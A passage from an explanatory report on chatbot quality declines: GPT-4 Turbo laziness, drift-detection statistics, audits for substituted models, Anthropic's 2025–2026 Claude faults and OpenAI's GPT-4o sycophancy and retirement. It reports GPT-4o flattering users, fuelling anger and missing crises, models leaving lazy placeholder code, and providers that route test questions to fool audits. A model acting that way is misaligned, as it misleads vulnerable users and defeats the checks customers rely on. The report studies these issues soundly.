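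The gap was only 5%, however, and it came from a single prompt. CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing it, and Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* judged the idea unproven. Even if the effect is real, a 5% shorter answer is very different from one that stops halfway through.

The Decoder described another theory, that OpenAI had cut costs by distilling GPT-4 Turbo, or training a cheaper model to imitate a more expensive one. Outsiders could not check how OpenAI had built the model, but they could measure its laziness. The developer of Aider, an AI coding tool, assembled 89 tasks that tended to trigger it. In each, the model had to move a piece of code out of a long section of a file, and an automatic check then tested for missing code.

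Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks in Aider's usual format for edits, while the June version of GPT-4 passed 26%. The difference of about five tasks could easily be luck, although the older model was at a disadvantage because 28% of the files were too long for it. Changing the format made a much bigger difference. When Aider asked for edits as a "unified diff", the standard way programmers list added and deleted lines, the scores rose to 61% for GPT-4 Turbo and 59% for the June version. GPT-4 Turbo also left lazy comments in place of code in 4 tasks instead of 12. Users had been trying emotional appeals too, such as telling the model that they had no hands or would tip it $2,000, but these lowered its scores.

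So GPT-4 Turbo could often do the whole job but did not always do it when asked in the ordinary way. In the LeetCode test, the June version had similarly often written correct programs that failed only because of the extra text around them. OpenAI treated this as a fault, and its *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), published on 25 January, announced a new version "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) reported the chief executive's claim of success in February, but a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor cited an Aider test that found the opposite. OpenAI presented the fix as making the model more thorough on tasks such as coding, not as loosening a safety measure.

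### How many tasks it takes to detect a decline

A sound test for drift runs the same tasks on dated versions of the model and compares the results. The correct answers should vary, so that a model can't score well by always giving the same one, and the test should score content separately from format. Rewording the prompts also helps. In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed prompt sensitivity among the hard problems of evaluation, since a result may reflect the tester's wording more than the model.

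The tester should also run the same version twice, because a chatbot often gives different answers to the same question. When Chen and colleagues repeated their opinion survey on the same version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% changed, so most of that difference was real drift. Few studies take this check far enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews research on drift and finds no study that states the smallest change its method could reliably detect.

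That smallest change depends mainly on the number of tasks. Suppose a model used to complete 80% of some kind of task and a user suspects that it now completes 75%. By the usual standard, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and should detect a real fall of this size 80% of the time. The number of tasks needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

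where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those error rates. With 0.80 and 0.75, this gives 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,100 tasks per version.

A large fall is much easier to detect. About 80 tasks per version are enough to detect a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 60%, while a fall to 78% takes about 6,500. Giving both versions the same tasks also helps, because only tasks on which their results differ show which is better. If the results differ on 15% of tasks, about 470 shared tasks can detect the five-point fall.

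Few users run so many. Someone who tries ten tasks will see at least four failures 12% of the time with the 80% model and 22% of the time with the 75% model, so a bad day like this is only weak evidence that the model has changed. If a million people each try ten tasks on an unchanged model, about 120,000 of them will have a day that bad, and they are the ones most likely to post about it. A forum can therefore fill with sincere complaints whether or not the model has changed. Reports carry more weight when many people describe the same new fault and others can reproduce it, as happened with some of Claude's faults in 2026.

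### Checking which model a service is running

Comparing dated versions works only if each version's name always refers to the same model. In 2023 OpenAI promised developers that it would not change the outputs of a dated version such as gpt-4-0314, while the plain name "gpt-4" pointed to the newest version. A model's behaviour can change greatly under a plain name. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues examined ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

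Even with a dated name, customers have to trust the company that runs the model. Several teams have developed ways to check by comparing the text of answers, which holds more information than a pass or fail and so requires fewer requests. The test by Gao and colleagues, which flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models, works like this. The tester collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts. A formula scores the similarity of any two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character or word fragment. The distance between the two sets is then

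D = S(trusted, trusted) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(trusted, service)

where each S is the average similarity of pairs of answers to the same prompt. If both sets come from the same model, answers should resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and D should be close to zero. To find out how large D can get by luck, the tester can mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two new sets, recalculate D, and repeat this many times.

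The test typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. The alterations included compressing the weights and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. Each audit of a real service cost less than a dollar. The test flagged every model that Perplexity offered and none from Microsoft's Azure. Some services' answers differed more from those produced by Meta's published weights than an entirely different model's answers would have.

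A service flagged as different is not necessarily worse. On a set of coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how far a service's outputs differed from another version's and the gap in their accuracy. Their method also requires a trusted reference. Meta publishes Llama's weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish those of their leading models, so their customers can only compare today's answers with ones saved earlier. That comparison would show whether the service had changed since then, but not whether it was genuine at the start.

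A dishonest provider can also try to defeat the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider that recognises test questions and sends them to the genuine model, or that mixes real and substitute answers at random. Mixing makes the substitution harder to detect because it shrinks the difference in results. If a service sends 10% of its requests to a model that succeeds 50% of the time instead of 80%, its overall success rate falls only from 80% to 77%, and a customer counting successes would need about 2,900 tasks per version to detect the drop.

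*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses both that problem and the differences among honest providers, which may use, for example, different system prompts or different settings for how varied the answers should be. These choices shift all of a service's answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model under any of the settings. *API-TAIL* looked for such answers and detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services.

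Customers of unofficial resellers have stronger reasons for suspicion than others. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three of these "shadow APIs", which are used by people who cannot afford or legally access models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The resellers' answers often differed from those of the official services in quality and safety, and some showed signs of coming from a different model than the one advertised. These customers may blame OpenAI or Google for a decline that neither company caused.

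These audits are less suited to detecting safety measures. Gao and colleagues used prompts such as passages from Wikipedia and programming exercises, which would rarely set off a safety classifier. A service could pass all of these tests and still send sensitive requests to a weaker model. To detect that, an auditor would have to test sensitive requests too and analyse them separately.

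## Claude in 2025 and spring 2026: real decline with no safety change

In September 2025 and again in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed after weeks of complaints that Claude had got worse. Safety measures caused neither decline. The 2025 faults were in the software that runs the model on servers, and the 2026 faults were in Claude Code, the coding tool built around the model.

### August and September 2025: faults in the serving software

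The company had responded differently in April 2024, when some users complained about Claude 3. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, and that the company could not see "anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). But the serving software can change Claude's answers even when the file stays the same. By 2025 Anthropic was running Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and tuning its software for each. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the faults that followed.

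The most widespread fault was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers it was preparing for a version of the model that could read a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. After one message had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too, so one user could get poor answers throughout a conversation while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Google's cloud service, the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so a customer who tested Claude there would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

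On 25 August Anthropic also misconfigured the servers that use Google's TPU chips. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks from the likely ones. The mistake occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and some code contained syntax errors. The problem lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

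The fault that was hardest to diagnose sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. To save time, the TPU software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and under some conditions this method returned completely wrong results. A workaround that engineers had added in December 2024, for what looked like a smaller problem, happened to hide the fault. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. Answers from Haiku 3.5 got worse, and some from Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 probably did too. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic eventually moved to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

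Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could choose a bad token and still pass a test. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers looking for the bugs often could not read the bad answers. Anthropic kept the controls and said it would build better tools for investigating reports within those limits.

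Users reported a confusing mixture of symptoms, which slowed the diagnosis, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to its servers. But the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed community reports with helping to isolate the bugs. In the log's 9 September entry, Anthropic wrote that the routing bug had affected a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may be true as an average over the month, but it poorly describes a fault that reached nearly a third of Claude Code users.

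Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service. It also said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Willison was glad to see so much detail but thought the company's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit".

### March and April 2026: the complaints about Claude Code

The next wave of complaints was mostly about Claude Code. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported users' complaints that it ignored instructions, took bad shortcuts and made more mistakes on long tasks. The most widely shared complaint was an analysis on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. It appeared to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, and called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks". According to the analysis, between late February and early March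 Claude went from reading several files before changing anything to editing almost immediately, which the analysis linked to a drop in how much Claude reasoned.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered on the forum Hacker News under the name bcherny. He suspected that part of the apparent drop came from a February change that hid Claude's reasoning from the screen and the stored transcripts without shortening it. But he confirmed two changes that did affect reasoning. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had varied its reasoning time from problem to problem, whereas earlier models had a fixed budget. In early March, Anthropic had also set Claude Code's default effort to medium.

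Anthropic had announced the lower default. The release notes of 4 March, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, call medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness", and Claude Code showed a dialog about the change, but many people missed it. One user in the Hacker News thread learned of it only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day of work as a result. Anthropic later added clearer notices, but most users stayed on medium.

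A popular theory was that Anthropic was short of computing power and was saving it for Mythos, a larger model announced in early April but not released to the public. The company denied that the change had anything to do with Mythos or a shortage, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*. There were signs of a shortage, though. Anthropic had suffered several outages and tightened its usage limits at peak hours. A leaked memo from OpenAI's revenue chief claimed that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity, although OpenAI is a competitor and not a neutral source. Later in April, Anthropic told Nolan (2026) that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure (*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*).

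Lower effort uses less computing power, so the change would have looked the same from outside whether Anthropic wanted to shorten waiting times or ration its chips. A shortage is plausible, but nothing published shows that it motivated the change.

### The changes Anthropic found

On 23 April Anthropic published its technical account. It called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff" and identified two further causes.

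| Change to Claude Code | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high effort by default | 4 March | 7 April for business and API customers, 22 April for Pro and Max subscribers |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April |

According to the account, Anthropic reversed the lower default on 7 April and had resolved everything by 20 April. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows, however, that the 7 April update covered only Team and Enterprise plans and customers who used the API or a cloud provider. Individuals on the Pro and Max plans got high effort back on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 two weeks later, in version 2.1.117 (NewReleases, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*). A Max subscriber still using Opus 4.6 on 21 April could correctly have complained that its default effort was lower than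 in February, and then read two days later that Anthropic had fixed this on 7 April.

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic tried to make idle sessions resume faster and more cheaply by clearing the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn. Claude carried on with less and less record of what it had been trying to do, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. Anthropic believes the bug also made usage limits run out faster, because the system could no longer reuse work saved from earlier turns.

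The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. The continuous tests Anthropic promised in 2025 were of limited use because they covered the live servers, which were working normally. Anthropic now says more of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

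The word limits held Claude to at most 25 words between tool calls (such as opening a file or running a program) and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. Anthropic found the 3% drop only after the complaints, when it ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every prompt change and to release risky changes gradually.

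These three changes explain many of the complaints, but probably not all. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, found Claude Code "extremely sloppy" over two weeks even at maximum effort. The lower default effort cannot explain that, although the reasoning bug might. The shift in the AMD logs began in late February, before any of the three changes. Hidden reasoning might distort a measurement of how long Claude thought, but it would not make Claude read fewer files. The variable reasoning time that began on 9 February is a more plausible cause, but Anthropic does not discuss it in its account.

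Some of the figures that circulated are weak evidence of a decline. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. This small difference between two models is little evidence of what happened to Claude Code in March. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, reported a 47% fall in code quality by his team's own measure. He worried that novice programmers may not notice the flaws before using the code. If he is right, a drop in quality can be a safety problem even when every safeguard is working.

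### What daily trackers could detect

Several independent projects now try to settle such disputes by testing Claude regularly. One of them, Marginlab, runs 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software problems. It runs them in Claude Code, so it can detect changes to the tool as well as the model. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the daily pass rate must change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. That threshold falls to 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks) and 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 tasks).

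The tracker's status was normal in early April, while the AMD analysis was spreading. This rules out a collapse on that kind of task but not a modest decline. For example, if the word limits lowered the pass rate by three points, the tracker would have needed more than two weeks to confirm the drop, and Anthropic removed the limits after four days.

*Did They Nerf Claude?* is a similar project that asks Claude 50 expert-level science questions twice a day. It has the same sample-size problem, and it is unlikely to catch a bug that starts only after a session has been idle for an hour. The project also deleted 21 runs that usage caps or server failures had spoiled, which keeps the scores comparable but leaves out some of the times when the service was at its worst.

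*Introducing* (Benenson, 2026) proposed collecting users' verdicts on their coding sessions. Claude Code already asks users how it is doing, but only Anthropic sees the results. Benenson's Code Canary, launched in March 2026, lets developers rate their sessions and publishes the ratings. The ratings cover long sessions that users interrupt and leave idle, which a daily benchmark misses. But like forum complaints, they can reflect users' rising standards.

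### Suspicion of later safety measures

People who have experienced an unexplained decline are probably quicker to see the next safety measure as a covert downgrade. This is an inference from what some users said at the time, not from a controlled comparison.

The reception of Mythos supports this. Anthropic said it was withholding the model from the public because of security concerns, but Nolan reports that some people wondered whether the company lacked the computing power to offer it widely. Users were complaining about Claude Code at the same time. Just after Cherny said that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, someone on Hacker News who claimed to have written the AMD analysis alleged that Anthropic had cut reasoning according to server load and then hidden it "so no one could notice". Even after the technical account, one user told the company, "I don't trust that all issues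 have been resolved."

There is also evidence against this view. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of secretly cutting costs before any company had admitted to a decline like these, so suspicion doesn't depend on an admitted decline. Mythos was expensive to run, which gave people a separate reason to doubt the official explanation. The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5 that users protested in June 2026 was real, so their anger can't be attributed to earlier bugs. The people quoted in news stories are also among the angriest. Willison (2026), by contrast, accepted Anthropic's explanation that the models themselves were not to blame.

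A company also learns very little from the word "nerfed". In the spring of 2026 it could have referred to the effort setting, the deleted reasoning, the system prompt or no change at all, and Anthropic said it had trouble at first telling the reports from the usual variation in feedback. When a user on Hacker News complained that Claude rushed its work even on high effort, Cherny asked for the ID of a bug report so that his team could check for a fault. A specific symptom also helps. For example, Thai characters in an English answer point to the serving software rather than a safety filter.

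## GPT-4o: removal, return and final retirement, 2025 to 2026

Unlike the Claude users, who complained that a product had got worse, many ChatGPT users objected in August 2025 because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, a model they liked, with a newer one that the company considered better in almost every way. GPT-4o was released in May 2024 and had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days. OpenAI brought it back within days and kept it for another six months, even though the company already knew that GPT-4o tended to flatter people and sometimes failed to notice signs of delusion.

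### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic, or eager to please, which became a public embarrassment. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One user tested it with a joke business plan, a cafe serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

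The cause was how OpenAI trains its models. In one stage, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them for qualities such as accuracy and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

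Some employees had noticed the problem before the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many candidate versions and tested the best few on small groups of users. Users who received the version known internally as HH preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". It had no sycophancy test that could have outweighed those favourable results, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

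In this case the backlash made the product safer, because the most vocal users wanted a less agreeable chatbot. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day. However, the rollback restored only the late March version, which was also sycophantic. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the March version was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because an earlier version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. The company also promised to block future releases over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

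By then, OpenAI treated the share of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure of success. Employees credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima. The company had trained updates to the model on millions of comparisons in which users picked the answer they preferred. This training probably contributed to both the model's flattery and the user loyalty that OpenAI encountered in August.

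### Removal without notice, and return

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast. As each account received GPT-5, it lost GPT-4o and seven other models. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers kept access to the old models through the API.

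OpenAI removed GPT-4o partly to simplify a confusing menu of models. GPT-5 chose automatically between faster and more thorough models, so people no longer had to know the difference between o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 was also less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking, so the removal had a safety benefit, although OpenAI had not presented it mainly as a safety measure.

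Some people complained that the change had broken their working routines, and others that they had lost a friend. The system that chose between models had also failed for part of the rollout, which added to the complaints about quality. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) quotes Altman as saying that, as a result, GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

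On 8 August Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. Subscribers could select it again by 11 August. The next day Altman said it was back in the menu for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it. He also promised a warmer GPT-5, higher usage limits and clearer labels showing which model was answering. Free users stayed on GPT-5.

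Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work "was a mistake", as quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The newsletter's columnist argued that users should get at least several months to move to a new model, unless keeping the old one risked catastrophic harm.

### From return to retirement

The dispute continued after GPT-4o returned. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was rerouting some sensitive conversations away from the model, which angered the same users again. The company also faced internal pressure to win people back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

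Questions about GPT-4o dominated a live question-and-answer session later that month. Altman replied that the model was harming some users but that paying adults would keep access to it, at least for now. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote in a post, later deleted, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon."

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that user feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, that people could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

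The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o. It could have amounted to hundreds of thousands of people. It was also a share of all users, although only paying users could choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Paying users also had to select GPT-4o from a submenu for every new conversation.

OpenAI officials gave another reason in internal meetings, according to people briefed on the decision. They said the company had difficulty containing the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer alternatives. The public announcement did not mention this. By then OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users.

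More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement, but OpenAI went ahead. The company risked less than it had in August, when it replaced a model that was still the default with one that was malfunctioning. By February few people used GPT-4o, and those who did could switch to newer models with adjustable personalities. The lawsuits and the company's own worries about harm probably also made a second reversal less likely.

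Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI said that nothing was changing in the API "at this time", but on 17 February it removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the name developers had used to access the version in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version left in the API dated from November 2024, so someone who tried to recreate a lost companion there would have got a model without the 2025 updates.

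### What the protesters said they wanted

Three studies of the protest are based on counts of social media posts. They cover only what people wrote publicly about losing GPT-4o, so they provide little evidence about users who switched to GPT-5 without comment.

The smallest study, *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), covers the first 48 hours of the backlash. Naito collected 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, more than 90% of them from X, and sorted them into six categories. A post counted as showing attachment if, for example, it described the model as a partner or the only friend who understood the writer. Attachment appeared in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%).

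Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others, but the study does not test that explanation. The posts are also not a representative sample of Japanese- or English-speaking users. Part of the gap comes from jokes and memes, which went into a leftover category that held 24 of the English posts and 10 of the Japanese ones. Excluding that category still leaves a gap, with 91% for Japanese and 56% for English. Naito and GPT-5 Thinking classified the posts separately and disagreed on 27, which Naito then settled.

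Naito argues more broadly that companies can easily make a popular chatbot safer only for a limited time. Once people see the chatbot as a companion, they may experience a safety update as having that companion taken away, and making the update hurts the company's business. OpenAI's quick reversal fits this argument, although OpenAI was also responding to complaints about lost work and lack of notice.

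Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written from 6 to 14 August by only 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post. About 13% described dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks, 27% described emotional attachment, and 6% described both. Most posts fitted none of the study's categories.

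The emotional posts show why a more capable replacement did not satisfy these users. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The user could still give a new model in ChatGPT the same name, but believed it could not be the same companion. Replika's users had reacted similarly in 2023.

Lai also asked why private disappointment had turned into a protest about rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used language about rights, consent or having a say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often they used language about grief or friendship. Lai concluded that taking away the choice of model helped turn complaints into demands for fair treatment.

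The percentages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is, because most of the difference comes from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which also used the language of rights. In another 41 posts, users said explicitly that OpenAI had removed a choice, but without such strong words. These posts used the language of rights no more often than the rest. Someone angry enough to write "forced" may simply be more likely to write about rights too. Lai describes the result as an association and treats the jump among the most strongly worded posts as suggestive.

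*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the movement demanded. It covers 61,846 original #keep4o posts in 38 languages, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement in February. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, classified the posts using Wu's written definitions and found at least one specific demand in 27,560 of them.

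| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour, including rerouting and safety mechanisms | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Stop portraying these users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
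| Give reasonable notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term or release its weights | 4% |
| Compensate users | 1% |

A post could contain up to three of these demands, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Calls for openness and access were the most common, but a substantial minority of posts included objections to changes in how the model behaved. That category combines safety mechanisms with rerouting and other adjustments, so the figures can't be used to count the people who wanted weaker safeguards. Of the posts with such objections, 39% also included a claim that there was no adequate substitute, and 30% included praise for GPT-4o's style or the quality of its answers.

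Wu also counted the reasons people gave for keeping the model. Trust or an ongoing relationship appeared in 37% of the posts that gave a reason, and conversational style or answer quality in 31%. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared history of working together. Many protesters wanted working tools back, but more wrote about how the model treated them.

These percentages are provisional. Wu had checked the coding of reasons on a sample of 200 posts, using five AI models and one person, and found reasonable agreement on the main categories. Wu had not yet checked the coding of demands in the same way, so small differences between rows of the table mean little. The accounts also averaged nearly ten posts each, so a few committed campaigners could have strongly influenced the totals.

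### Whether later models were colder

Many of these users said that GPT-5 and its successors had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by giving three OpenAI models the same emotional conversations. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, including a lonely retiree who comes to depend on the chatbot and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. Each scenario had ten user messages, fixed in advance. The researchers ran each scenario five times per model, which produced 2,100 replies. An AI system scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

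| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising danger but more willing to give advice that, under the scoring rules, should come only from a professional. Both of these changes were statistically significant.

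The most worrying result came in the self-harm scenario and does not show in whole-conversation averages. GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis averaged only 3.6 in its second and third replies, and in two of the five runs it failed to recognise the crisis at that stage. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. In a scenario about panic attacks, GPT-4o did better, scoring 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice against GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

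Whether that second difference is a loss depends on what one wants from a chatbot. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 and also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, praised GPT-5 for fitting its recommendations to the person's symptoms, where a chatbot might just suggest a crisis line. Some of those answers could score lower under a rule that penalises a chatbot for acting like a clinician.

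Keeman and Keeman suggest that people preferred GPT-4o because it was less consistent. Users remembered its occasional unusually moving replies, while a person in distress might never realise that it had missed a crisis. Their empathy scores only weakly support this explanation. GPT-4o's scores varied slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, but o4-mini's varied most, and that model never inspired the same affection. The researchers respond that few people used o4-mini for conversation.

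The study does not prove that users imagined the change. Its scoring system belongs to a company that Michael Keeman founded, and no human experts checked the scores. All three models scored close to nine for empathy, which left little room for differences to show. The researchers also accessed the models through the API with their own system prompt. They tested GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the main GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

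A reply can acknowledge someone's feelings and still sound less warm. OpenAI said that returning users had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and Altman promised in August to make GPT-5 warmer. Users most likely noticed a real change in tone and called it a loss of empathy. The study gives good reason to doubt that GPT-4o understood people in distress better than its successors did.

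### Whether the return was a retreat on safety

OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o can be called a retreat because the company already knew about the model's problems. Days before launching GPT-5, it acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", in a post that Willison quotes. GPT-5 did better on both, but OpenAI gave paying customers the old model back within days of their complaints. Altman still said in October that GPT-4o harmed some users, yet the model remained on sale until February.

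Limiting GPT-4o to subscribers greatly reduced its number of users, but those who remained may have been more vulnerable. They had to pay and then select the model for every new chat, and people with a strong attachment to it were the most likely to do so. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, along with survey answers from more than 4,000 users. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Whether heavy use caused these outcomes or unhappy people used chatbots more, the heaviest users needed the most care. Payment is also a poor way to decide who gets a riskier model, because it doesn't indicate a person's state of mind.

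The other reading is that OpenAI corrected a badly handled product change and kept most of the safety benefit. GPT-5 remained the default, and free users, the great majority, never got GPT-4o back. OpenAI did not withdraw a filter or retrain a model to refuse less. The rerouting that began in September gave GPT-4o's users some protection they had lacked in the spring. The most common demands in Wu's study were for explanations and access, which a company can provide without weakening any safeguard. Taking a companion away overnight can also cause harm, as the distress of Replika's users had shown.

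The harm that GPT-4o caused after its return is hard to measure. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots and says that most involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default in the world's most popular chatbot for over a year, so it would appear in many such cases even if it were no riskier than other models. Measuring the harm would require comparing similar people who used GPT-4o and GPT-5 during the extra six months that GPT-4o was available, and none of these studies does so.

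OpenAI partly retreated by bringing GPT-4o back for subscribers only. It was right to give people time to adjust, but it could have done that with a fixed end date. If it had announced in August that it would retire GPT-4o in 90 days, users could have saved their work and said goodbye, and the model would have been gone by mid-November. Instead, they kept the model for six months and learned its retirement date only 15 days ahead. The delay prolonged the risk without giving users much of the notice they had asked for.

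The protest also influenced later models. In its retirement announcement, OpenAI promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals" and "overly cautious or preachy responses". A model can be friendlier without flattering users, and in October 2025 OpenAI had added guidance against its models encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. But users' approval had misled the company in April 2025, so a warmer model needs testing for sycophancy before release.

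### How retirement policies changed

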